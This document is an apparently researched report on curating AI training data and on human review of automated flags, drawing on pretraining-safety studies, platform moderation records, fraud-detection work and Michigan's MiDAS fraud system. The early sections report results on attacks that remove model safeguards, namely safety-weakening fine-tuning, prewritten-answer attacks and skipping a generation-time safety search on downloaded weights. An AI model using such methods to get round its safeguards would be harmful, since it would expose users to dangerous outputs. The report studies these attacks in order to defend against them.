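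The argument is much weaker for dangerous knowledge. Toxicity is mostly a matter of how a model behaves, and a model that has learned every slur does no harm as long as it doesn't use them. But a model that has learned a weapons protocol is dangerous because anyone who can run it without its safeguards can extract the protocol, and the safeguards are easy to remove once a developer releases the weights. Without steering, the 4chan model was more toxic than the one trained on C4 alone, and an automated attack succeeded against both about 80 percent of the time.

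A model does not seem to need the dangerous details to recognise a dangerous request. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes models that learned to refuse medical questions after filtering had removed most of their medical knowledge. Li and colleagues tested only toxicity and left other kinds of unwanted text to future work.

### Rewriting and tagging harmful text

A developer can also keep the flagged text but present it to the model differently, most simply by adding a label. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) attached each sample's toxicity score to the text, either as a number or as a sentence saying whether it was toxic. The user can then start a prompt with the label for harmless text. When Li and colleagues tried both versions on their own small models, toxicity fell from 41 to 22 and 19 on one test but hardly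 changed on another.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined tagging with rewriting in a model of 1.7 billion parameters. Their method has five steps:

1. **Scoring.** Two classifiers rate each web page from 0 (safe) to 5. The higher score counts, so that fewer harmful pages get through.
2. **Rewriting.** A language model turns pages with scores of 1 to 3 into lectures, podcasts or conversations that explain why the subject is sensitive. With other rewritten material, this produced about 100 billion tokens.
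3. **Refusals.** Pages with scores of 4 and 5 become dialogues in which someone asks for something harmful and the assistant declines and explains why.
4. **Moral education.** A language model turns those dialogues into articles about the ethics of the request.
5. **Tagging.** A special marker for unsafe content goes into the harmful passages at random, in about 5 percent of positions. When the finished model writes, a search procedure considers several continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the marker.

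After ordinary refusal training, attacks on a standard model and the new one almost always failed. Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned both on school maths, which is harmless but tends to weaken refusals. The attack success rate rose to 38.8 percent for the standard model and 8.4 percent for the new one. The table shows the result as they added each component.

| Pretraining data | Attack success after maths fine-tuning |
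|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 23.0% |
| Tags and the search procedure | 8.4% |

Tags and the search procedure account for about half of the total fall, but they depend on the developer controlling how the model generates text. Someone who downloads the weights can leave out the search, and attacks on the model would then succeed around 23 percent of the time.

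Deleting every page with a score above 0 made the model slightly easier to attack than a model trained without filtering. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it. The difference is only five points and could partly be chance, but it agrees with the results on recognising toxicity. Pages with low scores also include a lot of ordinary history. One rewritten page was a listing for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The rewrite is a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child, and the printed excerpt mentions neither Duluth nor 1920.

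*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that safety data helps ordinary generation more if added at the start of pretraining or a fifth of the way through than if added later.

### Deletion compared with rewriting

For personal data, rewriting has a clear advantage over crude removal. Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Refinement*, invented 10,000 companies whose current chief executives were public knowledge and whose incoming ones were secret. They trained one model on the raw descriptions, one on the descriptions after a commercial detector had blanked out personal data, and one on the descriptions after a language model had rewritten them.

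| Training text | Public facts answered correctly | Private facts revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 32% | 26% |
| Blanked out by detector | 0% | 0% |
| Rewritten by language model | 25% | 0% |

The detector blanked out every name, while the language model could use context to identify the secret ones. Jiang and colleagues also rewrote 100,000 pairs of 4chan messages. This lowered the average toxicity score from 0.19 to 0.13, and a model trained on the rewritten messages answered 92 percent of questions about facts from the original posts. They did not compare rewriting the toxic posts with deleting them.

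By one estimate, rewriting a whole dataset could take up to a third of the computation needed to train on it. If a filter flags 5 percent of the text and only that part is rewritten, the figure falls below 2 percent.

Asking a model to rewrite toxic text politely may not be enough. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote a collection of hate speech and fine-tuned an older model, GPT2-XL, on the result. The original model produced at least one toxic continuation for 54 percent of prompts. Rewriting with instructions alone reduced this to 48 percent. Also suppressing words favoured by a second model trained on the hate speech reduced it to 26 percent. The full method, which also writes several versions of each text and keeps the one that best combines low toxicity with closeness to the original, reduced it to 18 percent. However, the output became less varied,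 with about half as many distinct word pairs as before. This study did not compare rewriting with deletion either.

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) compares the two in a medical safety test, and rewriting did worse. One attack starts a harmful answer for the model to continue, and the other fine-tunes the model to remove its safeguards.

| Treatment of unsafe text | Prewritten answer succeeds | Fine-tuning attack succeeds |
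|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewritten in safer form | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Safety reflections added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

A stricter filter, which also removed every mention of an unsafe outcome, reduced the success of both attacks to nearly zero. But the model's accuracy on safe questions dropped from 73.5 to 53.9 percent, because knowing which treatments are safe depends partly on knowing which are unsafe. The paper's own method, which adds regular reflections on safety to the training text, kept accuracy at 75 percent.

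Rewriting did well in Maini and colleagues' experiment and badly here, probably because the harm was different. A rewrite that keeps the facts removes an insult but leaves a dangerous fact in place. The cost formulas give the same answer. Let *s* be the share of the damage that survives rewriting, *t* the share of a good page's value that rewriting destroys, and *g* the computing cost. Rewriting beats deletion if:

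$$g + p\,s\,a < (1-p)(1-t)\,b$$

For abusive text, suppose a bad page does as much damage as a good page is worth, half the flags are right and computing costs almost nothing. Rewriting is then better whenever *s* and *t* add up to less than one, which even a mediocre rewrite can achieve. For dangerous instructions, with *a* = 10, *b* = 0.01 and 8 percent of flags correct, deletion is safer because rewriting would have to remove about 99 percent of the damage, even if it preserved good pages perfectly.

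Deleting flagged data doesn't guarantee safe behaviour either, because a model can combine what it learns from harmless examples into unsafe output. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found this in image generators. Models trained without any image that a safety filter had flagged still produced some unsafe pictures. The filtering did not reduce image quality. Later fine-tuning on only safe images raised the rate of unsafe outputs again.

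When pages are rewritten, people have the manageable job of comparing a sample before and after. Maini and colleagues read examples from across the range of safety scores and used what they found to revise the rewriting instructions. A reader who saw that the postcard conversation had lost its place and date could add a rule to keep names and dates, and the next run would apply it to every page.

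## Records from content moderation

Like curators of training data, social media companies must choose whether to remove what their detectors flag automatically or have a person check it first. The largest companies make this choice for millions of posts a day and publish some of the results. Their records also include successful appeals, which reveal mistakes that might otherwise have stayed hidden. No training filter produces this evidence. When YouTube removes a video, it notifies the uploader, who can appeal and have a senior reviewer look at the decision again.

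### YouTube with few reviewers

YouTube's detectors normally pass suspect videos to human reviewers. In March 2020, as COVID-19 closed offices, YouTube announced that automated systems would start removing some videos without human review. According to *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company chose to remove many more videos without review and accept more mistakes. The alternative was to act only on the flags that its remaining reviewers had time to check, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online.

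The table shows figures that Google, YouTube's owner, published before and during the change. The online video news site Tubefilter (2020) reported the figures for late 2019, and its article *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* gives those for 2020.

| | Oct–Dec 2019 | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.9 million | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
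| Appeals | 109,000 | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 24,000 | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 22% | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Between the first and second quarters of 2020, removals nearly doubled and reinstatements nearly quadrupled. Users appealed 2.7 percent of removals in the first quarter and 2.9 percent in the second, so the higher appeal rate explains little of the increase in reinstatements. Appeals succeeded twice as often in the second quarter, which suggests that a larger share of removals were wrong.

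The period when YouTube did without many of its reviewers is the closest thing to a natural experiment on removing the human check, but YouTube also deliberately accepted lower accuracy on violent extremism and child safety, where it removed more than three times as many videos as before. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. Some of the extra mistakes therefore came from a lower threshold, and the published figures don't separate them from the mistakes that reviewers would have caught.

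The number of wrong removals is also unknown, but it was at least roughly 161,000. If the appealed removals were typical, half of all 11.4 million removals were wrong. That is probably much too high, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have been treated unfairly. But many people with good grounds probably never appealed. YouTube had mostly stopped giving creators penalty points for videos it removed without human review, so they had less to contest. Few people will appeal the removal of a video that hardly anyone watched, and three quarters of the removed videos had ten views or fewer (MyJoyOnline, 2020).

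YouTube says that in an ordinary quarter, its reviewers look at millions of automatically flagged videos and decide that they break no rules. If the company had removed even a fraction of those without review, it would have made far more than 161,000 mistakes.

By September 2020, YouTube was bringing back more human moderators because its automated systems had removed too much borderline material, according to a *Financial Times* report quoted in *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020). YouTube sent the returning moderators to the areas where they would have the most impact.

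### When moderators overrule bots

Reddit leaves most moderation to volunteers, who run their own discussion groups with help from bots. A typical bot removes any comment that contains a listed word, and a volunteer who sees the removal can reverse it without waiting for an appeal. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million actions by moderators and bots in 24 groups that chose to publish their logs. Most of the groups covered politics or other contentious subjects, so they are not typical of Reddit.

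In the study, a case counts as disputed if at least two moderators, human or bot, took conflicting actions on the same post or comment. Disputed cases accounted for 13.5 percent of all actions. In 87 percent of those cases, a bot acted first and a person last, and in 93 percent of these, the person restored what the bot had removed.

The 93 percent figure is calculated only from disputed cases, so it is not the bots' error rate. Suppose a bot removes 1,000 comments, and moderators check 100 of them, agree with 90 removals and restore 10 comments. Only those 10 count as disputed, and a person overruled the bot in every one. The equivalent figure would be 100 percent, even though the bot was wrong about only a tenth of the comments that anyone checked. The 93 percent is high mainly because bots usually remove posts and rarely approve them.

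The logs allow a rough upper limit on how often people overruled the bots. Disputed cases contain about 578,000 actions, with at least two in each case, so there were at most 289,000 cases. By the published percentages, people restored a bot's removal in at most 235,000 of them, or about one for every eight of the bots' 1.88 million actions. Alipour and colleagues also report that only 46 percent of disputed cases involved a bot, which contradicts the 87 percent unless the two figures measure different things. With the lower figure, the limit is about one in fifteen. Neither ratio is an error rate, since people may never have looked at most of the other removals.

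Trolling and "brigading", where users of one group descend on another, were relatively common among the disputed moderation cases on Reddit, because a moderator has to judge what someone intended. Spam, bare links and formatting violations made up a larger share of undisputed cases. These resemble the faults that the automatic rules in *Olmo 3* remove from web text, which is some evidence for applying such rules without human review. Language models matched the moderators' final decision less often in disputed cases than in undisputed ones, so handing the disputed cases to a language model would not have settled them.

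### A lower limit on mistakes

Appeals and reversals reveal only the mistakes that somebody noticed. Three Meta employees have shown how a company can still use them to test its claims about accuracy. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, start from the number of removals that a company reverses on appeal, *R*. Each reversal is an admission that a removal was wrong, unless the company restored the post for some other reason, such as goodwill or new evidence. If *ε* is the share of reversals made for other reasons, the number of wrong removals, *F*, must satisfy:

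$$F \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,R$$

Suppose a company aims to keep wrong removals to 3 percent or less. It removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals. If every reversal corrected a real mistake, at least 4.7 percent of the removals were wrong and the company missed its target. The target allows 30,000 mistakes, so the company met it only if at least 17,000 of the reversals (36.2 percent) were made for another reason, such as goodwill. Outsiders can judge whether that is plausible.

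The limit holds no matter who appeals, though if most users don't appeal, *R* is smaller and the limit is weaker. It also holds before all the appeals have arrived. In this example, the company would know it had missed its target after about 64 percent of the reversals.

The million removals might include 47,000 mistakes or 400,000, because nobody has checked the ones that were not appealed. Multiplying the success rate of appeals by the number of removals would give a good estimate of the total only if the appealed removals resembled the rest, which they almost certainly do not. A low count of reversals therefore doesn't prove that the removals were accurate. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that only a random sample can provide information about the removals that nobody appealed.

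For a quarter that Google's *Transparency Report* was showing in March 2025, YouTube listed 9.5 million removals, 482,000 appeals and 72,000 reinstatements. Users appealed 5.1 percent of removals, almost twice the rate in the second quarter of 2020, but a smaller share of appeals succeeded, at 15 percent. Reinstatements fell from 1.4 to 0.8 percent of removals. The removals may have become more accurate, or more users with weak cases may have begun to appeal, and the figures are consistent with either explanation.

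Even as lower limits, these percentages are only approximate. Agarwal and colleagues require every reversal to come from the same group of removals being counted, but Google counts a reinstatement in the quarter when it happens, even if the removal came earlier. The appeal reviewer must also use the same evidence and standard as the original decision. A company that restores posts whenever it is in doubt will reverse some removals that were correct under its own rules.

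The same reasoning applies to harmful posts that a detector misses. Each post that a company leaves online and then correctly removes after a user reports it is a confirmed miss, so there must be at least as many misses as removals of this kind. The work is purely theoretical, and Agarwal and colleagues did not test it on Meta's records.

### How much hate speech a fixed staff can catch

For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) drew a random sample of tweets. They collected the public tweets from a single day in September 2022, before Elon Musk bought Twitter, and had trained native speakers label 540,000 of them in eight languages. Three people labelled each tweet using Twitter's definition of hate speech. On average, 0.29 percent of tweets were hateful, and 80 percent of the hateful tweets were still online five months later.

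The researchers then tested whether detectors could have done better. For each language, they looked for a threshold that gave the best publicly available classifier both high precision and high recall, but found none. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released after they had collected the tweets, caught most of the hate speech but had very low precision.

The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2 percent with the highest scores. Because only 0.29 percent of all tweets were hateful, roughly one tweet in 22 in that group was hateful. Removing the whole group automatically would delete about 21 non-hateful tweets for each hateful one and still miss about half of the hate speech. A person could pick out the hateful tweets in the group, but would have to read about 22 tweets on average to find each one.

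Most of the false positives were offensive tweets that did not attack a protected group, such as an ethnic or religious minority. Someone who swears at a referee uses much of the same vocabulary as someone who abuses an immigrant, but has a different target. Ordinary abuse is also far more common than hate speech, so even a classifier that gives most offensive tweets a low score will rank many of them near the top. They made up 38 percent of the highest-scoring 0.5 percent. Specially assembled test datasets can hide this problem if they contain too few of these tweets. The classifiers also flagged people who quoted hate speech to criticise it, much as HarmFormer wrongly flagged news reports.

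Tonneau and colleagues simulated moderators reviewing the tweets in order of priority. They ranked tweets by combining the classifier's score with the number of reactions each tweet received in its first ten minutes, so that moderators would see the most widely read hate speech first. With the numbers of moderators that Twitter had reported, the simulated moderators prevented only 24.5 percent of users' exposure to hate speech, averaged over six languages. Moderation made a meaningful difference in English, French and German but almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. About 1,000 moderators were enough to prevent most of the exposure in German, while a comparable result in Arabic required at least ten times as many.

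At $20 an hour, adjusted for local purchasing power, preventing 80 percent of exposure in English would have cost about 1.3 percent of Twitter's annual revenue. Doing so in all eight languages would have cost 7.9 percent. These estimates are probably high, since the researchers assumed slower review than companies are likely to use. But they don't account for reviewers' mistakes about borderline tweets, on which even the trained annotators often disagreed.

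Combining the score with a tweet's reach follows the logic of the cost rule, in which the damage from a miss matters as much as its probability. Training documents have no audience, but some appear many times in a corpus, or in a later stage of training where each one probably counts for more. A curator with few reviewers could have them check those documents first.

### Meta's change of January 2025

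In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of posts a day from Facebook and Instagram. It estimated that one or two in every ten removals might have been mistakes, not counting its action against large spam attacks. The next month, it announced that its automated detectors would focus on illegal content and severe violations, and that it would rely more on user reports before acting on less severe ones.

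The company described how it carried this out in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). It audited its automated systems and switched off those that made too many mistakes. It also raised the thresholds for removal and, in some cases, required several layers of review. By the company's count, mistakes in the United States fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025.

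Much of that drop may have come from Meta removing less content. Meta acted on 3.4 million Facebook posts for hateful content in early 2025, its lowest figure since 2018, and spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Social Media Today pointed out that a company that removes far fewer posts will make fewer mistakes even if its detectors are no better.

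Precision avoids this problem because it is a share of removals. Meta estimates it by auditing a sample of removed posts. Two people may check the same post, with a third to break ties, according to *Precision* (2025). Meta first published results in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), which reported precision above 90 percent on Facebook and 87 percent on Instagram. By the middle of 2026, precision was around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). About one removal in eleven on Facebook was therefore still a mistake. The earlier estimate was one or two in ten, but the two estimates may not cover the same kinds of removal.

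Even a small percentage of mistakes can affect a lot of posts. Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that, by Meta's figures, more than 36.5 million items on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram were wrongly flagged in the third quarter of 2025. A single fault in an automated system can also cause many errors quickly. Meta disclosed in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period at the end of 2025.

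Meta tracks the harmful posts it stopped removing through prevalence, its estimate of how much of what people see breaks its rules. Precision does not measure these posts. After the change, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to about 0.09 percent in early 2025 and had reached 0.20–0.21 percent by mid-2026. Meta attributes the latest increase to world events, and it has also changed how it trains the reviewers who label the samples. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, objects that Meta also changed its definitions of a violation in January 2025, so that some harmful posts no longer count and comparisons with earlier figures are unreliable.

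Outside groups report larger increases. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a classifier on nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at members of the US Congress. Abusive comments tripled after the change and violent threats quadrupled, according to Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026). The classifier was only about 79 percent accurate, and Meta responded that the prevalence of hate speech had stayed stable throughout 2025, as Ynet News' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reported. American politics also became more violent during this period, so some of the increase might have happened under the old rules. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) mentions the killing of the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman in 2025 and a shooting at a dinner attended by President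 Trump in April 2026.

Meta now relies on user reports. When researchers at the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, reported hateful and extremist material to Instagram, 93 percent of it stayed online, according to The Forward. The researchers chose the material, so the figure is not an estimate for all reports. But the material included posts linked to designated terrorist organisations, which are among the severe violations that Meta had promised to keep pursuing. Sending a flag to a reviewer helps only if the reviewer applies the rule correctly. In *Letter to Meta* (2025), US senators Lujan, Rosen and Heinrich describe antisemitic posts that Meta left up after two rounds of review.

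When a language model predicts with high confidence that a flagged post breaks no rule, Meta takes the post out of the review queue, which leaves its reviewers more time for likely violations. A curator could clear the least suspicious flags in the same way, but would need to check a sample of the cleared items for dangerous ones.

### No one appeals for a deleted document

Developers don't notify a web page's author when they delete a copy of the page from a training set. Nobody appeals, so *R* is zero, and the formula shows only that the number of wrong deletions is at least zero, which is useless. Users also don't report the dangerous documents that a training filter misses.

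Something similar happened on Instagram in the second quarter of 2020, when the pandemic left users without a working appeals process. The digital rights group EFF compared Instagram's figures for images removed as child nudity or sexual exploitation. In the first quarter, the company removed about a million images, and users won 16,200 appeals. In the second quarter, it removed about half a million and restored ten images. If its detectors had been as accurate as before and users had still been able to appeal, it would have restored roughly 8,000. Instagram had probably kept removing images by mistake, but almost none of the mistakes were discovered.

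A company can look for mistakes without waiting for complaints. In the same quarter, Facebook restored 533,000 of the 8.7 million posts it had removed as terrorist content, without any user appealing. A curator would have to look for mistakes by auditing samples of deleted documents, which requires saving the deleted text.

Each mistake also does much less harm in pretraining than in moderation. Creators can lose their audience and income when a video is wrongly removed, so one error in eleven is a serious failing for Facebook. If a pretraining filter wrongly deletes a web page, the page stays online and the model loses one document out of hundreds of millions. The models in *Deep Ignorance* probably lost millions of harmless pages without a clear drop in general ability. Moderation is a better guide for small fine-tuning sets, where each example matters more.

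Appeals would also be a poor way to find the most serious losses in pretraining data, which affect whole kinds of text. Someone whose page C4's word list deleted could have shown that the deletion was wrong, but could not have seen that the list removed some dialects far more often than others.

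## Records from fraud operations

Fraud departments also divide flagged cases between machines and people, and they can measure the cost of each mistake in money. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes how one large online shop handled credit-card purchases in 2019. A model gave every purchase a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The shop automatically approved the 82.1 percent that scored below 500 and declined the 3.2 percent that scored above 617. Analysts checked the purchases in between, along with some others that the shop's own rules selected.

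An analyst could approve a purchase, decline it, or escalate it to a senior colleague, who might call the customer. About 15 percent of the purchases in the middle band were fraudulent, so declining the whole band would have turned away between five and six honest customers for each fraudster. For a purchase of value *v*, the two possible mistakes cost:

$$\text{missed fraud: } \alpha v \qquad \text{honest purchase declined: } (\beta + \delta\lambda)\,v$$

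Here *α* covers the lost goods, the card company's charges and the extra fraud that a lax shop attracts. The shop loses the sale with probability *β* and loses the customer for good with probability *δ*, and *λ* is the customer's expected future business as a multiple of *v*. Both costs grow with the value of the purchase, but the analyst's time does not, so a check may be worthwhile for a laptop but not for a paperback.

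### Staff numbers set the alert rate

A fraud team usually starts from the number of cases its analysts can check and works back to a threshold. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) assumes that an analyst spends 20 minutes on each alert and has six productive hours in a shift, which allows 18 alerts a day. With *n* analysts, *c* alerts per analyst and *V* transactions a day, the highest workable alert rate is:

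$$\text{alert rate} = \frac{n\,c}{V}$$

Ten analysts can check 180 of a million daily transactions, or 0.018 percent, so the bank has to set its alert threshold so that only 180 transactions score above it. On a busy day the threshold rises, even though no transaction has become safer. If 0.2 percent of transactions are fraudulent, as in the card data behind *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), there are 2,000 fraudulent transactions a day, and the analysts will find only 9 percent of them even if every alert is right.

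Rules set without regard to review capacity can raise far more alerts than a team can check. In one of the hypothetical Rwandan scenarios, a set of simple rules raises about 533,000 alerts a day, which would take nearly 30,000 analysts to check, so a real team would check only the alerts it happened to reach.

### How many alerts come to nothing

Banks also have to look for money laundering, and most still use fixed rules to raise alerts that analysts then check. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) cites industry estimates that more than 95 percent of these alerts are false positives. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of the field, also treats false positives as a key problem and calls the switch to machine learning more an aspiration than a reality. If 95 percent is right, a bank that froze every flagged account would freeze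 19 honest customers' accounts for each launderer's, which would be worse than the high cost of reviewing the alerts.

Claims that a new model solves the problem should be checked against the base rate. One model in the quantum computing paper flagged 60 percent of suspicious accounts and 15 percent of honest ones, and half of its alerts were correct. The paper describes this precision as roughly ten times better than that of the rules. But 20 percent of the accounts in its synthetic test data were suspicious. If only 1 percent were, the same model's precision would be below 4 percent, which is no improvement on the rules. According to the paper, precision would fall in real use.

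A narrower target can make alerts much more reliable. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a working system that detects money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. Its yield rate, a measure of how many alerts are worth an analyst's time, was over 89 percent, compared with 61 percent for the existing rules. Neither figure shows how many mules went undetected. Analysts also found it useful to watch doubtful accounts for a few weeks, because flagged accounts often showed clearer signs of crime in that time. Waiting does not help a curator judge a doubtful document, because the document does not change.

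### Real analysts and simulated ones

*How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) tested three professional analysts on purchases from the same online shop. Showing them the model's score made them about 25 percent faster but less accurate. In one version of the test, which showed the score with an automatic explanation of it, they caught 27 percent of the fraud, declined 10 percent of the honest purchases and were right 59 percent of the time, taking about 50 seconds per purchase.

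Half of the test purchases were fraudulent, so guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time. The analysts were used to a fraud rate of about 15 percent, which may explain why they approved so many. If they declined the same shares of fraudulent and honest purchases at that lower rate, about two thirds of the purchases they declined would be honest.

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts, using the real fraud rate, letting the analysts escalate cases, and measuring the money lost through mistakes. They found no evidence that the explanations improved the analysts' decisions. A curator who plans to show reviewers the detector's reasons for a flag should therefore test whether those reasons improve the reviewers' decisions.

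Larger experiments use simulated analysts. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) simulates 50 analysts reviewing applications for bank accounts. The applications come from a public dataset of one million, generated from anonymised real ones. Each analyst's chance of a mistake depends on the details of the application, and some analysts rely heavily on the model's score.

The simplest policy automatically declines the highest-scoring 5 percent of applications in each batch, sends the next highest to randomly chosen analysts until they have no time left, and accepts the rest. This lowered the total penalty for mistakes by 18 percent, from 918 for the model alone to about 755. Predicting each analyst's mistakes and using those predictions to assign applications did slightly worse in mixed teams, with penalties of 765 to 790. The researchers suspect that the analysts' past decisions included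 too few real frauds to show who was good at spotting them. In some teams with more predictable analysts, such as those who each relied on only a few details, using the predictions worked better than assigning applications at random.

Under the simplest policy, raising the share of applications that analysts could review from a fifth to half changed the cost by less than 2 percent. The extra applications had lower scores, so probably few were fraudulent. In this simulation, a manager could have cut the review work by more than half with little effect on the cost.

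Review also failed to correct the model's age bias. The model alone wrongly declined applicants in one age group three times as often as those in the other, and models trained on this dataset tend to disadvantage people aged 50 and over. The gap was slightly wider with the simplest policy, because most of the simulated analysts had a similar bias.

The deferral study by Alves and colleagues, which limits how many cases each reviewer receives, used only those of the same applications that had triggered an alert. Nine simulated analysts and a classifier each decided about a tenth of these cases. The table shows the weighted total of mistakes per 100 alerts, counting a missed fraud as 1, when 5 percent of honest applications triggered an alert.

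| Cost of rejecting an honest applicant | Reject every alert | Classifier decides all | Random assignment | Assignment by cost and capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 0.057 | 4.79 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 0.285 | 23.95 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 10.2 |

These costs leave out the analysts' pay. If a missed fraud costs $1,000, careful assignment saves $1.70 per alert compared with the classifier alone in the first row, $11.80 in the second and $38.80 in the third. Twenty minutes of an analyst's time at $20 an hour costs about $6.70, so review would lose money in the first row and save money in the others. Most of the first row's saving came from using analysts at all, and choosing the right analyst added almost nothing.

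The researchers designed each simulated analyst to do better on average than rejecting every alert, so the simulation could not have shown that analysts are useless. In the second row's scenario, the simulated analysts caught about 83 percent of the fraud and rejected 28 percent of honest people, while the three real analysts in the 2021 test caught 27 percent and rejected 10 percent. The tasks differed, but a team should measure its own reviewers before relying on savings estimated by a simulation.

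### Michigan's automated fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* sets out how it worked:

1. The software looked for mismatches between the wages that employers reported and the benefits that people claimed, then sent a questionnaire.
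2. Anyone who did not reply within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, received a finding of fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the person wrote that the mistake was unintentional.
3. The software demanded repayment and a penalty of two to four times the overpaid amount.
4. If the person did not appeal within 30 days or pay, the agency took their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

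These findings accused people of deliberate deception, but the software could not judge intent. It also averaged wages across each quarter, so someone who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks, including the weeks on benefits.

Michigan later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency reported the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

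| Who handled the case | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer only | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Press accounts often say the state reversed 93 percent of the computer-only findings. That figure comes from a first batch of 22,427 cases, which the Associated Press (2017) reported before the review was complete. If the final count includes that whole batch, the state reversed about 75 percent of the remaining computer-only findings.

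In most of the reversed cases, people had received too much money but had not intended to commit fraud. The agency did not refer cases to investigators at random, so part of the gap between 85 and 44 percent may come from differences between the cases. Even if human involvement caused the whole improvement, 44 percent of the accusations made with it were still wrong.

Staff could decide cases using the same rules as the software, and sometimes they did only clerical work. In one case, an employee typed in a man's old handwritten answers, and the software closed the case as fraud about four hours later.

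The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for the reversals among the first 14,454 cases with staff involvement. Averaged wages accounted for 72 percent of the reversals. Without those reversals, the rate would have dropped from 47.5 percent to about 13 percent. About another 22 percent of the reversals came from information that the agency had not obtained or considered when it first decided the case.

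The agency's consultants had recommended that an examiner review each of the computer's decisions, but an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, which made it easier to agree. Reviewers of training data could also tend to agree with the filter if their only instructions are the rules that produced the flags. They need to know what the filter is for, and restoring a document should take no more effort than deleting it.

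MiDAS also gives a rare measure of how many mistakes appeals can miss. Appeals resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases, while the state's review reversed about 44,000 findings that nobody had appealed. Even if every appeal succeeded, appeals revealed only about a tenth of the known mistakes. Many people learned of the accusation too late because the agency notified them poorly, sending some notices to old addresses or to online accounts that people no longer checked.

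One woman received a demand for $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty, and later filed for bankruptcy. The agency's director switched off the automatic fraud decisions after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. By August 2017, the state was refunding more than $20.8 million.

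A separate $20 million settlement received final approval in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). About 3,000 people share it (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024). The agency's errors had led to false accusations against about 40,000 people, but only some of them qualified for payment (Michigan Public, *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement*, 2023).

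### Blocked cases that never get a label

Shops find it hard to count the honest purchases they decline. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) explains that shops eventually find out whether an approved transaction was fraudulent, but nobody verifies whether a blocked one was. If a shop records every blocked purchase as fraud and trains its next model on those records, the new model learns to repeat the old one's mistakes.

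Suppose a model blocks all 1,000 orders sent to hotels, although only 300 are fraudulent. The shop's records will then show a fraud rate of 100 percent for hotel orders, and each new model trained on more of these records will block such orders with more confidence.

*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes a simple remedy, which is to approve a control group of purchases regardless of their scores. If the shop approves a random 5 percent of the hotel orders, or 50 orders, about 15 will turn out to be fraudulent. That suggests a fraud rate of 30 percent, give or take about 13 points. The shop loses money on those 15 orders, but it can reduce this loss by favouring purchases where a mistake would cost little or where the model is least certain.

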